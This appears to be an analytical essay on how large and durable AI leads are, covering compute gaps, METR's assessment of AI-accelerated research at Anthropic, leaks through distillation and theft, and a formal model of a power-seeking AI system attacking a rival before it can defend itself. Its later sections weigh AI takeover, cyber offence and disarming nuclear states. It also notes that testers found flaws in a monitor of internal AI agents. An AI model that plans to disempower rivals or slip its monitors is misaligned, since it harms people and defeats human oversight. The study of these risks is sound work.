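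Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Uncertainty about Horinger's capacity puts the range at 3 to 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a 14-fold gap is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months of growth. The record was indeed about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 27 months before the Horinger estimate.

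Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 per cent, a fivefold difference. New production is more uneven. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. This is not a comparison of countries, because Nvidia sells to many countries and Huawei is not China's only source of chips, but it suggests that China's share would fall if it had to rely on Huawei.

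High-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, is one of Huawei's main constraints. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period, which would offset much of China's gain.

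A change in American export policy could narrow the gap faster than Chinese chip production could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

China's best open model is three months behind, while one of its largest data centres is 27 months behind. Developers can evidently make up for much of a chip shortage by using chips more efficiently, copying, or renting chips abroad. American companies also get similar results with different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and judges that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic took first place on the index twice in 2026. Companies can also rent the computing power they lack, as Anthropic does with SpaceX's Colossus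 1.

### What public scores leave out

Public scores may miss the most important lead, because laboratories keep some of their strongest models to themselves. For example, independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that even the public Claude Fable 5 was hard to score, because its safeguards passed some requests to an older, weaker model. This happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one index. Scores for such a system measure what customers get and may understate what its developer can use internally.

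Two companies with equal public scores could therefore have private models that are months apart. The hidden gap could also be small, since every leading company may be holding back a better model. A model that only its developer can use could still speed up the developer's research, which is the use that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

Companies also keep the ideas behind their models secret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". If the title's estimate is right, the advance put Anthropic about six months ahead of its previous trend. How long such an advantage lasts depends on how soon others make or learn of the same discovery, which outsiders cannot easily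 observe.

### Acceleration inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence about unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

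METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Measure | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
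| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Some of the difference may also come from Anthropic catching up, since it trailed on the public index before June 2026.

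The acceleration is easier to see when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That argument fails once internal models are counted.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might soon be able to.

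Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR's judgement is still some evidence, because its staff saw the redacted material and were not obliged to reach this conclusion. But they had some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

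An earlier episode also shows that public and private accounts can differ. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on the models it expected rather than those it already had.

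Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Like Forethought's model, Cotra's estimate gives labour and computing power equal weight in finding better algorithms:

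speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to rise four- to ninefold for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak support. In May 2026 METR judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

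Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A lead of two or three months would then cover a substantial part of the transition. The extrapolation assumes there are no bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence about them.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

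IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff performed each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The rise since February is too large for modest rating errors to reverse. But a Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, and Claude's share of the progress may differ from the quarter of the work it leads.

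The amount of code that engineers produce is another possible measure. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reasons that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. A rise far above that limit suggests that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the extra code has little value. Some of the extra code may test more ideas without increasing the share that turn out to be good.

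All of these measures come from one company. If OpenAI and Google have sped up equally, Anthropic's position has not improved, and the same advantage in ideas now lasts for less time. If Anthropic alone has sped up, it may be pulling ahead even though public scores are equal.

### How leads leak

The simplest way for a developer to lose a lead is to publish the work behind it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes a field in which the leading laboratories regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and many good researchers preferred employers that let them publish because it built their reputations. A published idea still gave its inventor a temporary advantage, since others needed time and effort to use it. Companies therefore did original research partly to keep the skills they needed to absorb other people's discoveries. Leading developers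 have since become more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate, so the same skills are now useful for working out what a competitor has done.

Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025, for example, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory. Even a researcher who brings no documents may know which approaches failed, and so save the new employer months of experiments. Secrecy rules can't easily prevent this.

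Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and requires only access to the stronger model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations come from competitors and do not establish how much the Chinese models gained. Extensive distillation could explain Kimi's short lag, but so could good research by Moonshot.

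A developer can stop distillation by not releasing a model, since outsiders then cannot query it, but the developer loses the revenue. Leads in unreleased models should therefore last longer than leads in public ones.

Thieves can take technology that a company has not released. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese companies. Stealing a model's weights would have a more immediate effect, because a thief with enough chips to run the model would at once have the leader's current AI abilities and could use them for research. The weights would not reveal the methods behind the next model, though the stolen model might help the thief rediscover them.

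As AI agents take over research, they also need access to code and secrets. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Automation may therefore reduce the number of people who can leak secrets while adding software that an intruder could exploit.

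Open release limits how far behind anyone with enough chips can be. A state with the chips but no AI industry can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind the public frontier. It might not be able to build the next model, and it would fall behind quickly if Moonshot stopped publishing. But while releases continue, a leader has to compare itself with everyone who can run the best open model, as well as with the next-best developer.

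Bostrom argues that if openness gave everyone the same algorithms, the main remaining differences would be in computing power and data. China partly fits this description in 2026, since its developers are close to the leaders in algorithms but have far fewer chips. The shortage may matter more once AI does the research, because chips will then also determine how many researchers a country has.

Cotra's formula implies that a country with as many human researchers as its rival but a fifth of the computing power would improve algorithms about 45 per cent as fast. If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers were proportional to computing power, that country would also have a fifth of the labour and would progress only 20 per cent as fast. Segal also expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between the leading AI powers and those that follow. A follower could still make up the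 difference by copying, but only if the leader's discoveries kept leaking and the follower had enough chips to use them.

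## Attack time, defence time and lag

Whether a three-month lead matters depends on what the leader can do to its rival before the rival can protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between two AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically. The first tries to disable the second permanently before the second can complete a defence. In the basic version, the length of takeoff does not affect whether one system remains or two.

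### The model

Four lengths of time describe the contest:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI system comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
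- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers the other system unless that system has completed a defence. Takeoff in this sense differs from the interval, because a system may be able to attack long before it is superintelligent. Computing power, intelligence and other resources matter only because they affect the four times. A system without internet access, for example, needs longer to attack and to defend itself.

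Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give both systems the same takeoff time and make eight further assumptions:

1. The leader can attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can defend itself or pursue other goals.
2. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends itself as soon as it can.
3. Both systems know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack always succeeds against a system without a completed defence and always fails against a system with one.
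6. There is only one round.
7. Each system decides without knowing what the other has decided.
8. The systems cannot avoid the conflict by striking a bargain.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the two critical moments are:

earliest attack = TT + AT

earliest defence = LT + TT + DT

The leader wins if the attack comes first. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so one power remains exactly when

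AT < LT + DT

Suppose takeoff lasts twelve months, the second system starts two months after the first, an attack takes four months and a defence takes three. The leader can complete its attack after 16 months, and the follower can complete its defence after 17. If takeoff lasts only one month, the attack is complete after five months and the defence after six, so the leader still wins by one month.

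The condition favours the leader. If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins, however short the lag. The follower survives only if the lag plus the time it needs to defend itself is less than the time the leader needs to attack.

### Putting numbers in

Nobody knows how long an attack or a defence would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about the times into a probability that the leader wins. The leader is certain to win if defence takes longer than attack. It is also certain to win if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the attack then succeeds before the follower has finished its takeoff. If the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence alone, the leader wins only if the attack takes less time than the two combined. For example, a ten-day attack would succeed if the lag were six days and the defence took five, but would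 fail if the lag were four days and the defence took three.

Attack time, defence time and lag can come in six orders. The example probabilities are those of someone who is confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days, and who thinks defence will probably take about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Example probability | Powers remaining |
|---|---|---|
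| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | One or two |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | One or two |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the probability of a single power, since the leader may also win in the last two cases. Almost all of the 0.92 comes from the guess that the lag will be longer than the attack, which is far from certain. If the first two dangerous systems were only eight days apart, like the best public models of November 2026, and an attack took two weeks and a defence took three days, both systems would survive.

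The second method gives each time a normal distribution, with an average and a standard deviation (SD) that measures the uncertainty around it.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of one power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Nearly 1 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

The leader's margin is lag plus defence time minus attack time. In the first case it averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a negative margin is practically impossible. In the second case it averages −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, if the three times vary independently. The leader wins only if the margin is positive, which is at least 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.3%.

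These uncertainties are very small for quantities that nobody has measured. If the standard deviations of lag and attack time in the second case were 10 instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not include this variation among their examples, and do not offer either of their cases as a forecast.

### When speed matters after all

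Takeoff time cancels only because it is the same for both systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that one could give each system its own takeoff time, but they do not work out the consequences. If the leader's takeoff lasts TT₁ and the follower's lasts TT₂, the condition becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁)

A difference in the length of the two takeoffs can increase or reduce the follower's lag. A follower that starts its takeoff one month late and takes three months longer finishes four months behind. One that takes three months less, perhaps because it can copy the leader's methods, finishes two months ahead. Safety work could also make the takeoffs unequal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an "alignment tax", meaning that the extra constraints on an aligned system may make it slightly less capable. A careful leader could then lose some of its lead to a careless follower.

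Faster progress shrinks this part of the lag. If takeoffs of ten and fourteen months both become ten times as fast, the difference between them falls from four months to about twelve days.

A faster transition may also change the attack time, defence time and lag. The table starts with an attack time of 150 days, a defence time of 75 days and a lag of 51 days.

| What becomes shorter | Attack time | Lag plus defence time | Powers remaining |
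|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 51 + 75 = 126 | Two |
| All three times, by a third | 100 | 34 + 50 = 84 | Two |
| Attack and defence only, by a third | 100 | 51 + 50 = 101 | One |

The numbers in the first and last rows are Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own, but they used them for a different purpose. They started from the last row and argued that giving AI systems fewer resources could make attack and defence take half as long again, which would let the follower survive. The same arithmetic in reverse applies to anything that speeds up attack and defence without shortening the lag. If both become s times as fast and the lag stays the same, the leader wins when

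AT − DT < s × LT

In the example, s has to be more than about 1.47. However short the lag is, a large enough speed-up lets the leader win.

The effect of speed therefore depends on what causes the lag. If the follower started late because its government took three months to approve the project, faster AI does not shorten that delay. If the lag comes from research and the projects keep their ideas secret, it stays the same as they accelerate, like the gap between Kokotajlo's two cars, and a faster transition makes a single winner more likely. If the projects rely mostly on public discoveries, the lag shrinks as they accelerate. If it shrinks as fast as attack and defence times do, speed makes no difference to the outcome. But the lag may shrink faster than attack time, because an attack that needs new weapons or factories cannot speed up as much as software research, and then a faster transition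 helps the follower.

The cancellation also depends on the follower not starting its defence until its takeoff is over. One safety measure that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose is a head start, in which engineers find and repair an AI system's weaknesses before the system can do so itself. They treat this as a shorter defence time, but a longer takeoff would also give the engineers more time. Suppose people and weaker AI can do all the defensive work, beginning on the day the follower's takeoff begins. The defence is then ready after LT + DT, and the leader wins only if

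TT + AT < LT + DT

Suppose the lag is one month, the attack takes three months and the defence takes six, and people and weaker AI can carry out the defence without waiting for takeoff to finish. The defence is then ready seven months after the leader's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts one month, the attack is ready after four months and the leader wins. If takeoff lasts a year, the attack is ready after fifteen months, eight months later than the defence. The basic model leaves out this advantage that a long takeoff gives a follower. But if people and weaker AI could also carry out the attack, the length of takeoff would again make no difference to which was ready first.

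The shape of takeoff can matter too, as it does in Bostrom's example with a slow start and a fast finish. The basic model rules this out by assuming that a completed defence works however strong the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that shape would matter if the chance of success depended on relative strength. One formula they suggest is

leader's chance of winning = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

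where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that leader and follower spend on the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage counts. They do not apply it to a particular takeoff. On the accelerating curve K / (T − t), a six-month lead gives an advantage that grows from 1.25-fold to elevenfold. With capability in place of computing power and m = 1, the leader's chance of winning rises from 56 to 92 per cent.

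### Whether the leader would attack

In the basic model the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose by expected utility, which weighs the value of each result by its probability. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of victory, it attacks when

p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(no attack)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the follower alone is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 50. The leader attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If retaliation makes failure worth −100, the leader needs a chance above 80 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the values to come in this order, with victory worth far more than the other two. A failed attack could end the leader's trade with the follower or provoke a counterattack. Leaving the follower alone is also risky,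 because the follower might later overtake the leader and attack it.

The follower should try to defend itself even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time, because the effort is a small burden compared with permanent defeat. The two philosophers therefore expect attacks and defences in almost every case unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Heavy penalties make it more likely that several powers will emerge.

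Doubt about the follower's abilities has the same effect, and so does a small gain to the leader from ruling alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting what AI systems know about each other and designing them to care much less about the distant future. They think such measures may be more feasible than changing attack, defence or lag times directly. But developers would have to control what their systems value, and if they could do that reliably, misaligned AI would be much less of a problem.

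In their analysis, letting both systems choose between attack and defence makes little difference. The follower can win by attacking only if LT + AT < DT, and it risks defeat while it prepares. The leader has little reason to defend itself, because they consider attacking and failing roughly as good for it as defending successfully. That is doubtful where a failed attack would bring severe retaliation, and a leader in that position might well prefer to defend.

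A system that does not know whether it is ahead is more cautious about attacking. In one of their examples, a system knows that the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose an attack takes four months and a defence three. If the system is ahead, it wins, because its rival starts six months later and needs nine months to have a defence ready. If it is behind, its attack would be ready in ten months and its rival's defence in three, so the attack would fail. Attacking therefore gives it at most a 50 per cent chance of victory, and it may be attacked first if it neglects its own defence. So uncertainty about who is ahead makes it more likely that several powers will emerge. Secrecy about unreleased models creates such uncertainty, though a leader with good spies might not share it.

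Additional rivals also make a single winner less likely. The leader has to satisfy AT < LT + DT against each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of defeating them all would be about 66 per cent. If all five ran the same software with the same weaknesses, one method might work against all of them and the chance could stay close to 92 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think many powers are safer than one, therefore favour variety among AI systems. They add that variety could make it harder to align all the systems by the same method.

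They relax the other assumptions only briefly. Bargains would make an outcome with several powers more likely, particularly if both sides gained from trade. But they doubt such bargains would last, because each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength and the leader could still attack after receiving concessions. They also doubt that the model fits a conflict between AI and humanity, which would probably be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. The model may not fit wars between states either, since disabling a country's computers does not necessarily disable its army.

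### Whether attackers have the advantage

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, a difference that would by itself guarantee a single power. Their evidence comes from cybersecurity, where several studies conclude that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. They also cite Slayton's more sceptical *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), which uses the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme to argue that several factors undermine any such advantage.

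The main source for the claim about low investment is Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They consider a system with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker has enough resources to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side's finds are random. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the number it can expect to have is

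usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D is larger than N. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result is:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. The defender does even better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen if they use similar AI tools. But the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

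This weakens the argument for a single power. Powerful AI makes it easy to search for flaws, so two such systems would probably compete at high investment, where defence has the advantage. But a leader may reach that level before its follower does. If the leader can find eight of the ten flaws and the follower only two, the leader has 6.4 usable ones. This number falls to 1.6 once the follower can also find eight. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of striking first, which is central to the lag-attack-defence model, so their results cannot establish whether attack or defence takes longer.

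Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, because a large enough army can cover its whole border. But they expect missile attackers to keep gaining as both sides build more. If each defensive missile stops its target nine times in ten, about one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and about a hundred get through when each side fires a thousand. A leader with far more factories might therefore do better with missiles than with hacking. Drone attacks could eventually favour defence, because defensive drones might be able to fill the air around a target completely.

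### AI in cyber defence so far

Since 2025, AI has made it much easier for defenders to search their own software. In tests for a competition held by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who independently found 77 per cent of the flaws could still use about 30 per cent of the total. An attacker who used the same AI system and found exactly the same flaws could use only 16 per cent. The planted flaws may have been easier to find than real ones.

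In a more practical example, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla fixed them in a single release. A weaker Claude model had earlier led to 22 fixes. Mozilla considers the flaws finite and expects defenders to be able to find them all, which corresponds to the high-investment end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It also warns that AI could make software so complicated that new flaws appear faster than anyone can find them.

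Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, concludes that this technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. This is an exception to the claim Sotala cites him for, that attackers generally have the advantage.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence from many companies at once. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared thirteen of them with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The thirteen more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

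The share fell because these organisations disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. Attackers used about six or seven of the organisations' newly disclosed flaws a month both before and after the change. Mosk can rule out a doubling of such attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, and regards the fall in the share as suggestive. The data do not show whether users installed the repairs.

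The attackers in Mosk's study did not have Claude Mythos Preview, so the study tests the effect of giving defenders a head start. It provides little evidence about who would win if both sides had the same AI. In the lag-attack-defence model, a follower is in the opposite position because the attacker gets the stronger system first.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When the defenders also had to keep their services running, there was no statistically significant difference between the success rates of attack and defence. This is some evidence that attackers do not automatically have the advantage, although a competition is much simpler than a real network and a small difference could have gone undetected.

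Defenders have to repair a flaw after finding it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate bottlenecks and concludes that both have to keep pace with attackers. If finding flaws takes twenty days and repairing them takes thirty, finding them instantly still leaves a defence time of thirty days. AI can help attackers during that period. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google uncovered an AI tool designed to study security repairs and work out how to attack systems that have not installed them. An earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attack.

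The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and says the answer depends partly on who gets access to the models. Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools, while a hospital or power company needs to know that an AI-written repair will not shut it down. But the evidence so far does not justify assuming that defence will always take longer than attack, at least for software. This evidence makes the follower's lag more important in determining how many powers remain, because a follower can benefit from high investment only if it has capable AI early enough.

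A follower could shorten its defence time by using the leader's AI, if the leader allowed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a supplier or its government can withdraw this access. A country that depends on foreign AI to protect its networks could then take much longer to defend them than it had planned, just as its relations with the supplier's government break down.

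## What rival states can do before the leader has won

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted that their model of two AI systems fits wars between states. A nuclear-armed state can threaten retaliation long after it has fallen behind in AI, and it can attack the leader's project before it is finished. The state leading in AI can therefore dominate the world only if it becomes able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons before those rivals stop it.

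### How long a reaction takes

Rivals have to discover what the leader is doing, agree on a response and carry it out. They are in time if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the leader can disarm them

counting from the moment the leader's progress becomes dangerous. The time on the right may be longer than the rest of the interval, because a superintelligence might still need people or robots to build sensors and weapons before it could disarm anyone.

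*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, uses the Soviet biological weapons programme as a guide to how slowly governments react. It says that foreign inspections began two years after a defector disclosed the programme. The gap was probably nearer fifteen months, since the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989 and British and American inspectors first visited in January 1991. Either delay would be too long if the interval were one year, but not if it were three. The essay suggests that a state caught building superintelligence might likewise placate other governments with token concessions for a few months while it finished.

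Governments can also move much faster. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba six days after he first saw photographs of Soviet missiles there. But missiles were a familiar threat, and the photographs were clear. Evidence of an improvement in AI research is much less obvious, and leaders who had it might still disagree about what it meant.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS points out that if the transition is too fast, China may notice too late to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain one, and China would have nothing to prevent. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

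### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles. He thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

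*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by threatening to destroy their power grids and communications with a cyberweapon. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome their nuclear weapons as well. Only the second is clearly a decisive strategic advantage, because a state whose nuclear weapons still work can refuse the demands that matter most to it.

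In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the United States cannot force Russia to give way on its core interests, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of Carnegie, argue that this limit on coercion will hold as long as states keep a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own. An attacker could remove that capability by destroying the whole arsenal, cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or building very good missile defences.

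Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI might pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarine noise. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers on land are more exposed, because AI is good at sorting satellite images and could greatly reduce the area to search. Their owners can respond with netting, decoys and faster vehicles, which are cheap and low-tech enough for a state far behind in AI to use.

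An attacker also needs to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. But the chances are not independent if all the launchers rely on the same command network, since one cyberattack could then stop all 100 from firing. That may make hacking the most plausible way to disarm a nuclear power. Delaney notes that states can protect these networks by disconnecting them from all others. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real target, so a president would have to risk whole cities on an AI system's prediction that the plan would work.

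All of this concerns weapons people can already imagine. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects that countermeasures would thwart such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but it does not show that disarming a nuclear power would be easy or quick.

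Winter-Levy thinks the outcome will depend on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt, so a fast takeoff makes dangerous gaps more likely. Rivals might not notice that a leader had become much better at analysing data it already collected, whereas they would see it fill the ocean with sensors or build a huge missile defence. A software intelligence explosion could therefore threaten a nuclear arsenal with less warning than an industrial explosion would, although armed forces would still need time to test the new methods and rewrite their plans.

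### Sabotaging the project first

A rival that fears it could not survive the leader's success has a reason to act before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will therefore disable any project that seems likely to produce a strategic monopoly. Rivals would be in danger whether the leader kept or lost control of its superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

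Rival states would begin by spying on the leader. They would then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to corrupt training data or spoil a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. They would launch missiles at data centres only if these attacks failed, and escalate to a wider war only in dire circumstances. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The buried data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could attack it during construction.

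Delaney divides the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
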